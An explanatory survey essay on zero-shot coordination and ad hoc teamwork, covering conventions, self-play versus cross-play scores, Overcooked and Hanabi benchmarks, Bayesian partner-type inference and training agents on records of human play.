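# Zero-shot coordination with unfamiliar human partners, and what it means for safety

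## What makes it hard to coordinate with a stranger

Zero-shot coordination is the problem of building an artificial agent that works well with a partner it has never met, without first practising together or agreeing on a plan. People often solve small versions of this problem, such as when two of them meet head-on in a narrow corridor. They can pass if both step to their own right or both step to their own left, but if one steps left and the other right, they block each other again. This can happen even though both want the same outcome and neither side of the corridor is better.

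Engineers meet this problem whenever a machine has to share a task with someone it could not train with, such as a driver at a junction, a worker on an assembly line or a family in its kitchen. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020) named it zero-shot coordination in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, and gave the example of self-driving cars from different firms that have to deal with one another in new traffic situations every day. Some researchers build agents that work out the partner's plan during play. Others train agents on recordings of people or with many simulated partners, or use training methods meant to prevent habits that a stranger could not guess. Most recently, researchers have begun using general-purpose language models.

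*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes robots in a situation much like the corridor, where each can avoid a collision by swerving right, swerving left or slowing down. A robot that has practised only with a copy of itself learns to swerve, and whether it learns left or right depends on chance. Two such robots from separate training runs crash half the time. Slowing down needs no agreement about sides, but it takes longer, and practice with a copy gives the robot no reason to accept the delay.

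### Shared interests, conventions and focal points

A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose its next action from what it has observed. "Always step right" is a policy for the corridor, and so is "wait a second, then take whichever side the other person leaves free". The corridor is a common-payoff game, meaning that all players receive the same reward, so none gains from another's mistake. Zero-sum games such as chess are the opposite, because one player's gain is the other's loss.

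People who share a goal may still not know what to do to achieve it. The philosopher David Lewis explained why in *Convention* (1969). He called a combination of actions an equilibrium if no player could have done better by changing their own action alone. Lewis argued that when a cooperative game has only one equilibrium, reaching it is more or less trivial, provided that everyone understands the situation and expects everyone else to understand it. Coordination becomes difficult when there are two or more. The corridor has two, and a player who knows the rules perfectly still does not know which one the other player is heading for.

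Conventions remove that doubt. A convention is a pattern of joint behaviour that works because both partners follow it, though a different pattern would have worked as well. Driving on the right is the standard example. Lewis's definition is stricter. It requires that everyone in the group conforms to the pattern and expects the others to conform. They must have roughly the same preferences, and each must prefer general conformity so long as nearly everyone else conforms. They must also be people who would have preferred conformity to some alternative pattern if nearly everyone had followed that one instead. All of this must be common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on. *Convention for One Thought* (2026) describes Lewis's account as arguably still the received view in philosophy, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Convention*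 (2007) records objections to virtually every part of it, including the requirement of common knowledge. Software needs only the looser definition, because two programs can share a convention without either knowing anything about the other's knowledge.

Strangers can sometimes coordinate without a shared convention. The economist Thomas Schelling asked a group of students where and when they would meet a stranger in New York City if the two could not communicate. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal. Schelling called such an answer a focal point, a solution that people pick without communicating because it stands out and because each expects it to stand out to the other.

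Focal points depend on a shared background. Hu and colleagues note that an option usually stands out because of its label and what that label means to people with a common history, rather than because of anything in the abstract problem. An agent that learns a game from scratch has no such history, so to it Grand Central is option 17 of 400, with nothing to distinguish it from the others.

Before committing to an option, a player must be much surer of what the partner will do if a mismatch means a collision rather than a lost point. Lewis gives an example in which both players get 3 if they both choose the first action and 1 if they both choose the second. If a player chooses the first while the partner chooses the second, both get −26; the opposite mismatch yields 0. Let *p* be the probability that the partner chooses the first action. Choosing it too is worth 3*p* − 26(1 − *p*), while the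 second action is worth 1 − *p*, so the first is better only when *p* exceeds 0.9. A player who is 80 per cent sure should therefore give up the larger prize and choose the second action.

### Why practice against oneself works in chess

Self-play is training in which an agent plays only with copies of itself, so both sides improve together. It has produced programs that beat the best people at chess, Go and poker without ever having trained with them. Yet unfamiliar partners can still be a problem for agents trained this way.

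If self-play ends in an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game, the agent will score at least its equilibrium level against any opponent, even an unfamiliar one. If an opponent could push the agent's score lower by doing something unexpected, the same move would raise the opponent's own score. The opponent would then already have had a reason to make that move, so the game would not have been in equilibrium. Bard, Foerster and colleagues (2019) point out in *The Hanabi Challenge* that different equilibria of such a game are also interchangeable, so each player can follow a different one and neither loses by it.

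In a common-payoff game, a partner's unexpected move that hurts the agent also hurts the partner. Equilibrium therefore implies only that the partner has no reason to make that move. It doesn't protect the agent from a partner who makes the move by mistake, or who learned a different equilibrium and is playing that one well.

*On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the contrast with two small game trees. In each, the agent goes left or right, then the human goes left or right, and the game ends with a numerical payoff.

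In the competitive tree, the agent tries to reach a high number and the human a low one. The agent plans for the human's best reply, which would leave it with less than 3 if it goes left and 3 if it goes right, so it goes right. The human then mistakenly goes right too, and the agent gets 7.

In the cooperative tree, a high number is good for both the agent and the human. The best ending, an 8, lies to the left, so the agent goes left, assuming the human will complete the plan by going right. The human goes left instead, and both receive 1, the worst result in the tree.

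In both games, the agent assumes that the human will play optimally. This assumption is cautious in the competitive game, where the agent gains if the human plays worse than that, but optimistic in the cooperative game, where 8 is the most the pair can achieve and any departure from the plan leaves them with less. An agent trained by self-play in a cooperative game has in effect practised only with the ideal partner for its own habits.

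In the tree example, the human makes a mistake. The corridor example is harder because the stranger may be entirely competent and just follow a different convention, such as always stepping left. Making an agent tolerant of mistakes would not help it coordinate with a skilled partner whose conventions differ from its own.

### Self-play scores, cross-play scores and human proxies

Researchers measure this failure by running the same training method several times and pairing policies from different runs. Each run starts from a different random seed, the number that fixes the chance events in training, and produces a policy for each player in a two-player game. Let *J*(*i*, *j*) be the average score when the first player's policy comes from run *i* and the second player's from run *j*. With two runs, A and B, the scores form a 2-by-2 matrix. The numbers here are invented.

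| | B's policy in second seat | A's policy in second seat |
|---|---|---|
| **A's policy in first seat** | 40 | 200 |
| **B's policy in first seat** | 180 | 60 |

The self-play score is an agent's score with a copy of itself. For the method as a whole it is the average of *J*(A, A) and *J*(B, B), here (200 + 180) / 2 = 190. Cross-play means pairing agents that were trained separately, and the cross-play score averages the other two entries: (40 + 60) / 2 = 50. The gap of 140 points is the price of meeting a stranger. For any number *S* of runs, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026), in *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, give the general formulas, which amount to:

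- self-play score = (1 / *S*) × the sum of *J*(*i*, *i*) over all runs *i*
- cross-play score = (1 / (*S*(*S* − 1))) × the sum of *J*(*i*, *j*) over all pairs with *i* ≠ *j*

Pairing agents from separate training runs of one method is called inter-seed cross-play. It is easy to run and is the field's usual test, but because both agents come from the same code, it measures something narrower than coordination with a stranger. To check part of this concern, Wolski and colleagues built 11 competent implementations of one training method, varying technical details as independent programmers might, and tested them on Yokai, a cooperative card game. Pairs from the same implementation averaged 4.89 points, and pairs from different implementations averaged 4.85, so sharing code did not noticeably inflate scores, at least for that method and game.

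Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators*, call a high inter-seed score necessary but not sufficient for coordinating with a partner from a different tradition. A method whose runs cannot cooperate with each other is unlikely to work with other partners, but runs that cooperate well may only share a habit that the method reliably produces.

Testing with people is slow and expensive, so many studies use a human proxy, a program that stands in for a person in training or testing. Researchers usually make one by behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning on recorded human play to train a program to predict what a person did from what the person saw. Carroll and colleagues trained two clones on separate sets of human games, one to train their agent with and the other to test it, and found that training with a clone helped. Results with a proxy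 are evidence about people only to the extent that the proxy behaves like them.

### Two versions of the problem

Hu and colleagues framed zero-shot coordination as the problem of choosing a learning method for separate teams of designers to agree on. Each team builds its agents independently, and the agents must then cooperate in situations that nobody can specify in advance. The teams can share only the method, so they cannot train their agents together or settle on what any particular action will mean. *Expected Return Symmetries* (Muglich, Forkel and colleagues, 2025) adds that they cannot agree on random seeds, which would let all the agents arrive at the same arbitrary habit. Treutlein and colleagues proposed a stricter limit, under which designers could share high-level ideas but no code or parameters.

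Ad hoc teamwork is the older problem of joining unknown teammates whom one does not control and adapting to them during the task. *A Survey of Ad Hoc Teamwork Research* (Mirsky, Carlucho et al., 2022) lists three assumptions behind it: the teammates and the newcomer have not coordinated beforehand, the newcomer can change how the teammates behave only by acting within the task, and everyone shares an objective, though some may have side goals that do not conflict with it. The survey's running example is drop-in football, where a player who joins a match among strangers may notice that one of them is fast, treat that person as the striker, and revise the guess as the match goes on.

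In zero-shot coordination, the partner comes from a designer who was also trying to build an agent that strangers can work with, whereas in ad hoc teamwork the partner may be anyone, including someone with rigid and peculiar habits. For zero-shot coordination, Hu and colleagues also assumed no time to update a policy once play begins, but in ad hoc teamwork the newcomer is expected to learn during play. Researchers don't use the terms consistently, however. Mirsky and colleagues class zero-shot coordination as the special case of ad hoc teamwork in which all rewards are identical, and some recent zero-shot tests require agents to settle on a convention during a game.

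A human partner does not fit the zero-shot definition well, because people have not run the agreed learning method. Treutlein and colleagues defend the set-up as a model of people, in which separate training stands for each person's separate reasoning and the agreed method stands for the general approach that people share. Only tests with people can show how far this analogy holds. The analogy also leaves out cases in which people agree on something beforehand. Chirra and colleagues mention strangers in a pickup football game who decide who will play in goal, and card players who adopt a published set of signals without having practised together.

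### The test games

Most of the evidence comes from three games. Each gives all players the same reward, and each tests a different mixture of skills.

Carroll and colleagues built a simplified version of the commercial video game Overcooked in which two cooks share a small kitchen laid out on a grid. Both cooks can see the whole kitchen. At each timestep, a cook can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait 20 timesteps for the soup to cook, tip it into a dish and carry it to the serving area. Each soup they deliver earns both of them 20 points. Carroll and colleagues scored teams over 400 timesteps. Five kitchen layouts have become standard.

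| Layout | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Moving around in a small shared space without colliding |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Dividing the work so that each cook does what their position makes easy |
| Coordination Ring | Travelling between opposite corners of the kitchen without blocking each other |
| Forced Coordination | Planning jointly, because neither cook can deliver a soup alone |
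| Counter Circuit | Finding a less obvious plan: passing onions across the counter instead of carrying them round |

An agent that wrongly predicts what its partner will do can end up duplicating the partner's work. In one scene, a cooked soup is ready to deliver and a second pot still needs an onion. The human is better placed to add the onion, and the agent is better placed to deliver the soup, but the human starts towards the dishes. An agent that assumes an optimal partner expects the human to turn back for the onion, so it keeps heading for its own dishes, and both set out to deliver the same soup.

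Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025) redesigned the game Overcooked in *OvercookedV2* after concluding that agents in the original failed largely because they met unfamiliar situations, not because their conventions clashed. Each cook sees only the nearby part of the kitchen, which in their experiments meant two cells in every direction. The game has several ingredients and draws a recipe at random from several possibilities, and only a cook near the indicator can read it. Starting positions can also be random. A correct dish earns 20 points and a wrong one can lose 20. Without the penalty, a cook who could not see the recipe might ignore the partner and deliver each possible dish in turn.

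These changes force the cooks to pass information, and Gessler and colleagues designed three kinds of layout, each with a different way to do so. In Grounded Coordination, the cook who knows the recipe can press a button that displays it to the other, but pressing it deducts points. Test-Time Protocol Formation has no button, but both cooks learn whether a delivery was correct, and they can build a code from that feedback as they play. Demo Cook has neither the button nor the feedback, so one cook has to show the recipe by starting to make it, and the other has to infer it by watching.

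Agents trained by self-play avoid the button, which carries a penalty, and invent penalty-free signals, such as leaving an ingredient on the middle counter. On the simpler Grounded Coordination layout, they scored 154 with copies of themselves but −55 with unfamiliar agents (cross-play), which is worse than if neither cook had moved. Chirra and colleagues have since had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write policies for this layout as computer code, and those averaged 138 in self-play and 137 in cross-play.

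**Hanabi** is a card game for two to five people, who hold their cards facing outwards so that each player sees every hand except their own. The deck has 50 cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The team tries to build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. To give a hint, the player names a colour or a rank and points out every matching card in one teammate's hand. Each hint uses one of eight information tokens, and the team regains a token by discarding a card or completing a stack. The team loses one of its three lives when someone plays a card that doesn't fit its stack. It scores a point for every card in the stacks, up to 25, but scores zero if it loses all its lives.

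Bard and colleagues calculate that a team can give at most 29 hints in a game, too few to identify every card it needs. Players therefore read more into a hint than its literal content. If someone points out a single red card, the teammate may reasonably conclude that the card is playable now, since there was otherwise little reason to mention it. Bard and colleagues observe that human beginners reason this way in their first game. Agents trained by self-play also pack extra meaning into hints, but that meaning can be arbitrary. Carroll and colleagues describe one pair that came to use "red" or "yellow" to signal that the partner's newest card was playable, whereas a person who heard "red" would look at the red card.

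Hanabi also shows that agents can coordinate well with agents from other training runs but poorly with other partners. Chirra and colleagues tested agents from a reinforcement-learning method that strongly rewards randomness during training. The agents averaged 24.48 points with copies of themselves and 24.43 with agents from other runs. They averaged 11.64 with a bot trained on records of human games, and 4.41 with a bot that follows a set of conventions human players use, although that second bot scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. Three errors wipe out the score, so the drop in points may exaggerate the drop in quality of play, and neither bot is a person. Still, both bots play well with partners who share their conventions, and the agents had scored almost perfectly on the field's usual test, which pairs agents from different training runs.

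## Working out the partner during play: ad hoc teamwork

A Hanabi agent that fails with a partner who follows different conventions would do better if it could identify those conventions and switch to them. Ad hoc teamwork research starts from this idea. People adapt this way all the time. For example, a cook who joins a kitchen for one evening watches who chops and who plates, then does the remaining work.

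*Coordination and Adaptation in Impromptu Teams* (Bowling and McCracken, 2005) studied an early version of the problem in robot soccer. A single agent joined a team of unfamiliar teammates with their own skills, strategies and ways of coordinating. The agent used "play books", which are collections of plays. Each play describes what the whole team does, including when the play applies, when it ends and which role each member has, so a newcomer that recognises the play can fill the open role.

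In *Ad Hoc Autonomous Agent Teams*, Stone, Kaminka and colleagues (2010) challenged the field to build an agent that could "efficiently and robustly collaborate with previously unknown teammates" on tasks they can all contribute to. They imagine a cyclist badly hurt in a foreign park. The bystanders all want to help, but they share no language, and nobody knows who has a phone or first-aid training. The bystanders meet all three assumptions that Mirsky and colleagues later listed for ad hoc teamwork.

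Stone and colleagues also proposed a test. The experimenter draws a competent team from a pool, replaces a random member with the newcomer and records the team's score. After many draws, the newcomer with the highest total is the best teammate, at least for that pool.

Mirsky and colleagues divide the newcomer's job into four subtasks: representing what it knows about the task and possible teammates, modelling the teammates it actually has, choosing actions based on that model, and adapting when new information arrives.

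The corridor example shows the appeal of this approach. No fixed rule about sides works both with people who always step left and with people who always step right, but an agent that has seen its partner step left can pass them smoothly the next time. The agent doesn't need to know how its partner was trained or whether the partner reasons like the agent's designers.

### From a library of types to an action

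Learning a stranger's behaviour from scratch takes too long, because the stranger could be doing almost anything. Researchers therefore often give the agent a library of types, each a complete description of how some partner would behave. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, treat a type as a black-box program that takes the history of the interaction and returns a probability for each possible next action. An expert can write the types, or software can learn them from records of earlier partners. Because a type specifies what the partner would do in every situation, the agent can plan for situations in which it has never seen this partner.

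The agent then repeats a short cycle:

1. It holds a belief, which is a probability for each type in the library.
2. It observes the partner's action and multiplies each type's probability by the probability that the type gave to that action. It rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This is Bayes' rule.
3. It makes a best response, meaning the action with the highest expected payoff under the updated belief.

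Suppose that an Overcooked agent has two types in its library (the numbers are invented). When the pot needs an onion, type A fetches one with probability 0.8 and type B with probability 0.3. The agent starts at even odds. If the partner fetches an onion, the belief in A rises to 0.40 / (0.40 + 0.15), or about 0.73. After a second fetch it is

P(A) = 0.8² / (0.8² + 0.3²) = 0.64 / 0.73 ≈ 0.88.

Suppose the agent can either fetch the onion itself, which is worth 6 points whatever the partner does, or go for a dish, which is worth 10 points if the partner brings the onion and nothing otherwise. At even odds, the partner brings the onion with probability 0.55, so the dish is worth 5.5 points on average and the agent fetches the onion. After the partner has fetched twice, the probability rises to 0.74 and the dish is worth 7.4, so the agent goes for the dish.

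### When the partner is not in the library

The main objection to this method is that the library may not contain the real partner's type. For example, a person who fetches an onion half the time matches neither type, but has a one-in-four chance of fetching one on both of the first two occasions. If that happens, the agent is 88 per cent sure that the partner is type A, as before, and goes for the dish, which is worth only 5 with this partner.

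More evidence doesn't help, because the agent is 94 per cent sure of type B after the person fetches 10 times out of 20, and more than 99 per cent sure after 20 out of 40. Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the types in the library, so the agent becomes confident in whichever type fits least badly. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that a Bayesian player's predictions approach the truth, but essentially only if the player's belief gives some probability to everything that can really happen. A library of A and B gives no probability to a partner who fetches half the time in the long run.

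A wrong belief about the partner's type does harm only if it leads to a bad action. An agent that wrongly believes its partner is type B fetches the onion itself, which happens to be the right choice with this person too. Albrecht and colleagues work out how closely the types must resemble the real partner for the agent to still complete its task.

They also propose that the agent test its types during play. The belief only compares the types with one another, so a statistical test is used to check whether a type fits the partner. In the onion example, a true type B would fetch 10 or more times out of 20 only about 5 per cent of the time. The agent therefore has reason to doubt B even though its belief in B has reached 94 per cent, but 20 observations are hardly enough to settle the matter.

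People also change their habits partway through a task. After ten fetches in a row, the odds on type A are about 18,000 to 1. If the person then stops fetching, the agent needs eight refusals in a row before it rates type B as more likely. In earlier experiments with people, Albrecht and Ramamoorthy allowed for such changes by assuming that a person might switch between several simple types.

Barrett, Rosenfeld and colleagues, in *Making Friends on the Fly*, tested how far an incomplete library can go. Their system, PLASTIC, carries over what it has learned from past teammates to new ones. It does not use Bayes' rule in its usual form, because a type that gives an action zero probability drops to zero for good if the partner takes that action once, even if the type predicted everything else correctly. PLASTIC uses a gentler update:

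new weight ∝ (1 − η × loss) × old weight

The loss is 1 minus the probability of the observed action under that type, and η is at most 0.5, so even a completely wrong prediction at most halves the type's weight before rescaling.

With η at 0.5, two fetches in the onion example would raise the belief in A to only 0.66. After 10 fetches in 20, the agent would be 56 per cent sure of B instead of 94 per cent. This only delays the false confidence, since the agent would be 91 per cent sure after 100 fetches in 200. The agent also takes longer to recognise a partner who is in the library.

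Barrett and colleagues tested PLASTIC in a pursuit game, in which four predators on a grid try to catch a prey as often as possible in 500 steps. PLASTIC replaced one predator on each team, and its teammates were programs that students had written for a class assignment. Its library held only four hand-written teammate types, none of which correctly modeled the students' programs. PLASTIC simulated possible futures with teammates drawn from its current belief about their types, and chose the action that did best in the simulations. The teams averaged 13.36 captures with PLASTIC and 9.97 with the predator it had replaced.

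This result is good evidence that a rough library can be useful. It is weaker evidence that identifying partners helps, because PLASTIC also planned ahead, and a student's predator may have been a worse player. However, Barrett and colleagues report that PLASTIC behaved very differently with different teammates, so it was not just following one good all-purpose policy. When the teammates came from the four hand-written types, an agent that had to work out which type it had joined did only slightly worse than one that knew from the start.

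In another test, PLASTIC learned its types by watching 28 student teams for 50,000 steps each, then joined an unfamiliar 29th team. It again outperformed the predator it replaced. It did better when it had first watched the new team for 100 steps, and even 10 steps were enough to build a useful model. For simulated soccer, where planning by simulation is harder, a variant learned one policy for each past team and used the policy for the team that the current one most resembled. This variant outperformed the alternatives when playing with teams from the 2013 RoboCup competition. All these teammates were programs, so the tests don't show how many types would be needed to cover people.

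### Learned representations and hidden partners

A list of types is awkward when the real partner falls between two of them. Many later systems replace the list with a neural network that turns the partner's observed behaviour into a short set of numbers, which the agent uses to choose its actions. Designers no longer have to say in advance which differences between partners matter.

Shih, Sawhney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Critical Role of Conventions in Adaptive Human-AI Collaboration*, argue that modelling everything about a partner soon takes too much computation. Their agent separates what the rules of the task require from what depends on the partner's conventions. One part of its network is shared across all partners and is trained towards the average of the best responses to them. A smaller part is specific to each partner. If one action is best with every partner, the shared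 part selects it immediately. If the best action varies, the shared part spreads its probability over the good candidates, and the agent tries them out with the new partner. The partner-specific part has to be trained through repeated play, so the method is better suited to partners who will work together many times than to those who meet only once.

Ahmad, Nakisa and Rastgoo (2026), in *Adaptive Human–AI Coordination via Hierarchical Action Disentanglement*, aim to build an agent that adapts to its partner within a single game. One network uses its memory of the play so far to pick a skill that suits the partner, and another carries it out. Such skills tend to collapse into one behaviour during training, so the agent earns an extra reward for making them differ. Ahmad and colleagues report that the agent outperformed strong alternatives in Overcooked when paired with unfamiliar programs,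 a human proxy and real people.

All these methods rely on observing the partner's actions, but in a real kitchen the partner may be behind a shelf. In *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) present PIP, a system for this case. It separately estimates where the unseen partner is and will be, and what the partner is likely to do, both in the next few steps and in general. It also gives the policy a measure of how uncertain the location estimate is.

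Yang and colleagues tested PIP mainly in a burrito-making game in which each cook sees only a 7-by-7 window around itself. PIP trained with simulated partners from a generative model, which they had also improved, so they removed the parts in turn to see what each contributed. These are the average scores with 12 unfamiliar simulated partners in the most open kitchen:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
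| Baseline without either change | 163.3 |
| Improved partner generator only | 181.6 |
| Estimates of location and behaviour only | 183.1 |
| Both changes (PIP) | 249.0 |

Enlarging the baseline's network to match PIP's lowered the baseline's score to 145.8. Yang and colleagues also blocked the estimates from reaching a trained agent's policy. This hurt performance most with the partners who spent the most time out of sight, as would be expected if the agent was using the estimates to keep track of them.

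Sixty-six people then played one two-minute game with each of three agents, in random order and without knowing which was which. They averaged 476.0 points with PIP and 355.7 and 370.4 with the other two, and 48 of the 66 ranked PIP first. They also rated PIP more predictable, at 4.83 on a seven-point scale against 3.33 and 3.11. This is the most direct evidence here that an agent can work out a human partner during a first meeting. But the human test compared whole systems, so it cannot separate the effect of the estimates from that of the better training partners. Training the estimates also required the partner's true positions and future actions, which a simulator records automatically but which would be hard to collect in a real workplace.

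### The price of finding out

Even with the right type in its library, an agent has to act before it knows which type of partner it has. It may also have to choose whether to lead or follow. Stone and colleagues describe a simple case in which two players take turns choosing among three options with different average payoffs. One player knows the payoffs and can choose any option, while the other doesn't know them and can choose only the two worse ones. The informed player sometimes does best by giving up the top payoff for a turn to show its partner which of its two options is better.

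Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin (2026), in *ConventionPlay*, trained agents to make this kind of trade-off. They treat a convention as a set of policies that score well together, and identify conventions by grouping policies with similar cross-play scores. Some of the training partners follow one convention rigidly, while others can adapt to several conventions but not all. The agent has to work out which kind of partner it has from the partner's behaviour. It learns to try a more valuable convention first and to fall back on the partner's own if the partner doesn't follow.

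The tests used only simulated partners, in three games: matching a partner's choice over 20 rounds, meeting at one of six landmarks, and building an object together with a choice of tools. When some conventions were worth more than others, Sriraman and colleagues report that ConventionPlay gained 10 to 50 per cent with adaptable partners and lost 0 to 5 per cent with rigid ones. The largest gain came in the building game, where ConventionPlay scored 53.7 with adaptable partners and the best alternative scored 14.5. Agents trained only to follow tended to get stuck in that game, each waiting for the other to commit. The losses with rigid partners could be somewhat larger than 5 per cent. In one variant of the building game, the best alternative scored 81.3 and ConventionPlay scored 74.3.

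ConventionPlay does worse with rigid partners because it takes time to find out that they won't adapt. In the matching game, it took 3 to 6 rounds to match a partner who would never change, while most other agents took 1 to 3. That delay is acceptable when a mismatch loses only a few points, but on a factory floor, a mismatch could mean that the agent reaches for the same part as a worker at the same moment.

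An agent that maximises expected payoff takes such penalties into account. In Lewis's game with the penalty of 26, an agent that was 88 per cent sure of its partner would still play safe. But this protection depends on the accuracy of the estimate, and in the onion example an agent became 94 per cent sure of a type that its partner did not belong to. Some robots therefore lower their confidence in their model of a person when that person behaves unexpectedly, and some researchers are looking for safety guarantees for ad hoc teamwork that do not depend on identifying the partner correctly.

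The agent can also gather evidence before it acts. PLASTIC's results suggest that watching for a short time can help a lot, and a robot in a factory could watch a worker for an hour before joining in. A car at a junction doesn't have that much time. Its choices depend mostly on the beliefs it started with until the other driver has done at least two informative things, and the encounter may be over before that happens.

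## Learning from records of human play

A self-driving car at a junction has no time to learn how the other driver behaves, but it could start from a record of how drivers usually behave. Many researchers think any agent that will work with people needs a record of human behavior, because it can't learn some of what it must know about them any other way.

Their argument depends on conventions being arbitrary. Another convention would have worked as well, so an agent cannot work out from the rules of a task which one a group has settled on. It could simulate every road junction in the world, conclude correctly that driving on the left and driving on the right are equally good, and still not know which side people use in Ohio. More computing power doesn't help, because the agent lacks information about what people in Ohio do.

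People also play imperfectly, in ways that can't be worked out from the game's rules. In *Optimal Behavior Prior*, Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022) report that people playing Overcooked choose to wait on about 55 per cent of timesteps, because the game runs so fast, while an agent trained by self-play never waits. An agent that has practised only with partners that never wait will plan for a human partner to deliver ingredients sooner than a person does.

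To write all this down by hand, designers would have to know every relevant habit in advance, including those people follow without noticing.

### The Overcooked experiment

Carroll and colleagues tested the argument with very little data. They recorded people playing Overcooked together through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. After discarding incomplete games and very poor ones, they had 12 to 17 games for each of the five kitchens. They randomly split each kitchen's games between two clones, one used as the training partner and the other as the human proxy in the test. If they had used the same clone for training and testing, an agent could have scored well just by learning that clone's quirks.

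The clones sometimes got stuck walking into each other, so Carroll and colleagues added a rule that made a clone move at random after three timesteps in one place. When paired with copies of themselves, most clones scored about as well as an average person in three of the kitchens, but much worse in Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit.

Carroll and colleagues compared three main kinds of agent. The first trained by self-play, the second in a population of three agents that trained with one another, and the third with the clone. In most kitchens, the third kind began with self-play and switched gradually to the clone, because agents paired with a competent clone from the start tended to let it do all the cooking.

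The self-play and population agents scored far lower with the proxy than with their own training partners. They struggled even to match the score of a clone paired with the proxy. The agent trained with the clone did much better, and came closer to the score of an agent trained with the proxy itself.

The test with real people gave a weaker result. Sixty participants each played all five kitchens with one of the three agents. The agent trained with the clone did best in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of the other two agents in the remaining two. Its overall advantage over both the self-play agent (p = 0.01) and the population agent (p < 0.01) was statistically significant. But Carroll and colleagues had first removed 41 games in which the participant wasn't trying to cook, often because they were blocking the agent to see what it would do. With those games included, the advantage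 over the self-play agent just missed significance (p = 0.06).

Carroll and colleagues suggest that the gap narrowed because people adapt and the proxy could not. In Cramped Room, the self-play agent kept to one route to the serving area even when someone was standing in it. People worked this out and moved. In Coordination Ring, the self-play agent usually acted as if everyone would circulate in one direction, and it kept colliding with people who went the other way until they gave in. The agent trained with the clone had learned to take either direction when carrying onions. The self-play agent's scores with people therefore partly reflect their effort to accommodate it, and that effort would be a poor safeguard if the agent were a forklift.

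An imperfect human model can also make a planner perform worse. Carroll and colleagues built planners that search for the best sequence of moves and tested them in two kitchens. A planner that knew exactly what the proxy would do beat one that assumed an optimal partner. But a planner that relied on the other clone could do worse than one with no human model, because it and the proxy got stuck in loops that lasted for the rest of the game. This happened partly because both players always chose their single most likely or best move, to keep the search manageable, so neither ever broke a loop by accident.

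Wider state coverage might also explain the main result. A clone behaves more erratically than a self-play partner, so an agent trained with a clone encounters more situations, which might help whether or not the clone resembles a person. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, because the planners can handle any situation and still did badly when they assumed an optimal partner. But they had not ruled it out, and they proposed training one agent on many kitchens as a test.

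### How a few observations can select a convention

Self-play teaches skill but picks a convention by chance. A record of human play may be too short to teach the skill and still be long enough to identify the convention. Lerer and Peysakhovich (2019) combined the two in *Learning Existing Social Conventions via Observationally Augmented Self-Play*. Their agent trains with copies of itself to maximise

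expected reward + λ × Σ log π(*a* | *s*)

The sum runs over a small set of observations, each pairing a situation *s* with the action *a* that a member of the existing group took. π(*a* | *s*) is the probability that the agent would take the same action, and λ, which was 1 in the experiments, sets how much agreement with the group matters.

In Lerer and Peysakhovich's traffic game, ten agents cross a grid to reach their goals, gaining 1 point for each goal and losing 5 for hitting another agent. Over 20 training runs, self-play produced some groups that kept left and some that kept right. Lerer and Peysakhovich then trained a newcomer to join one of these groups. It needed only 20 observations, two from each driver, to learn which side to keep to. An agent that only imitated those 20 observations could not drive.

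In a second game, a speaker sees which of three landmarks is the goal and sends one of 20 symbols to a listener, who has to go to that landmark. There are 20 × 19 × 18 = 6,840 ways to give each landmark its own symbol. A new speaker can learn the group's code by imitation alone, because it only has to learn three symbols. A new listener also has to learn to move around. Imitation alone failed badly for the listener, but self-play with a modest number of observations succeeded.

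Observing other players can lead an agent to a convention that self-play would miss. In one hunting game, two players get 5 points each if they reach a stag together, but a player who reaches it alone gets nothing. A player can also collect a plant alone for 1 point. Agents trained by ordinary self-play ended up collecting plants in every run. An agent given a moderate number of observations of a pair that hunted often learned to hunt too.

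All the groups in these experiments were programs that had already settled into an equilibrium, as Lerer and Peysakhovich's method assumes, but people often haven't. This is partly why Carroll and colleagues trained against a clone, which can copy people's mistakes as well as their conventions.

Yang, Carroll and Dragan reduced the data that a clone needs by starting from a self-play agent and then training it on the recorded games. A clone usually starts as a randomly initialised neural network, which in effect predicts that people act at random until it is trained. Self-play has already trained the agent to use a pot, so it needs the human data only to learn how people differ from a near-perfect cook.

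They tested this on 40 kitchens drawn from about 10 trillion possible layouts, with one game in each kitchen and only half of the games used for training. In five new kitchens, an ordinary clone never delivered a soup, while a clone that started from the self-play agent scored much closer to the person it was copying. Yet the two clones predicted that person's moves about equally well. The ordinary clone did so mostly by overestimating how often the person would wait. This was a safe guess because the person waited more than half the time, but it made the clone wait too often to cook.

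The better clones also made better training partners, though sometimes only by slim margins. An agent trained with the ordinary clone did worse than one trained by plain self-play, so using a bad model of a person was again worse than using no model. All these tests used simulated people fitted to real data.

### Hanabi with thousands of recorded games

Hanabi players use many conventions, whereas choosing a side of the road takes only one, so an agent may need many more records to learn Hanabi. *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2022) used about 240,000 two-player games from an online platform. The simpler of its two agents was a best response to a clone. It averaged 23.19 points with that clone, but an agent can reach such a score by exploiting moves that only the clone would make. The second agent was therefore trained with a bonus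 for moves that people were likely to make, and with a partner that imitated players of several skill levels. During play, the second agent also looked ahead to avoid disastrous mistakes.

Fifty-six people then played one game with each agent and one with a human expert, without knowing which was which. They averaged 17.18 points with the second agent, 16.73 with the simpler one and 14.54 with the experts. With standard errors of about 1.3 to 1.5 points, these differences are suggestive at best. But the 14 participants who called themselves experts did better with a fellow expert, averaging 23.14 points, than with the second agent, averaging 19.29. Experts tend to share well-known sets of conventions, and few of them play on the platform that supplied the data.

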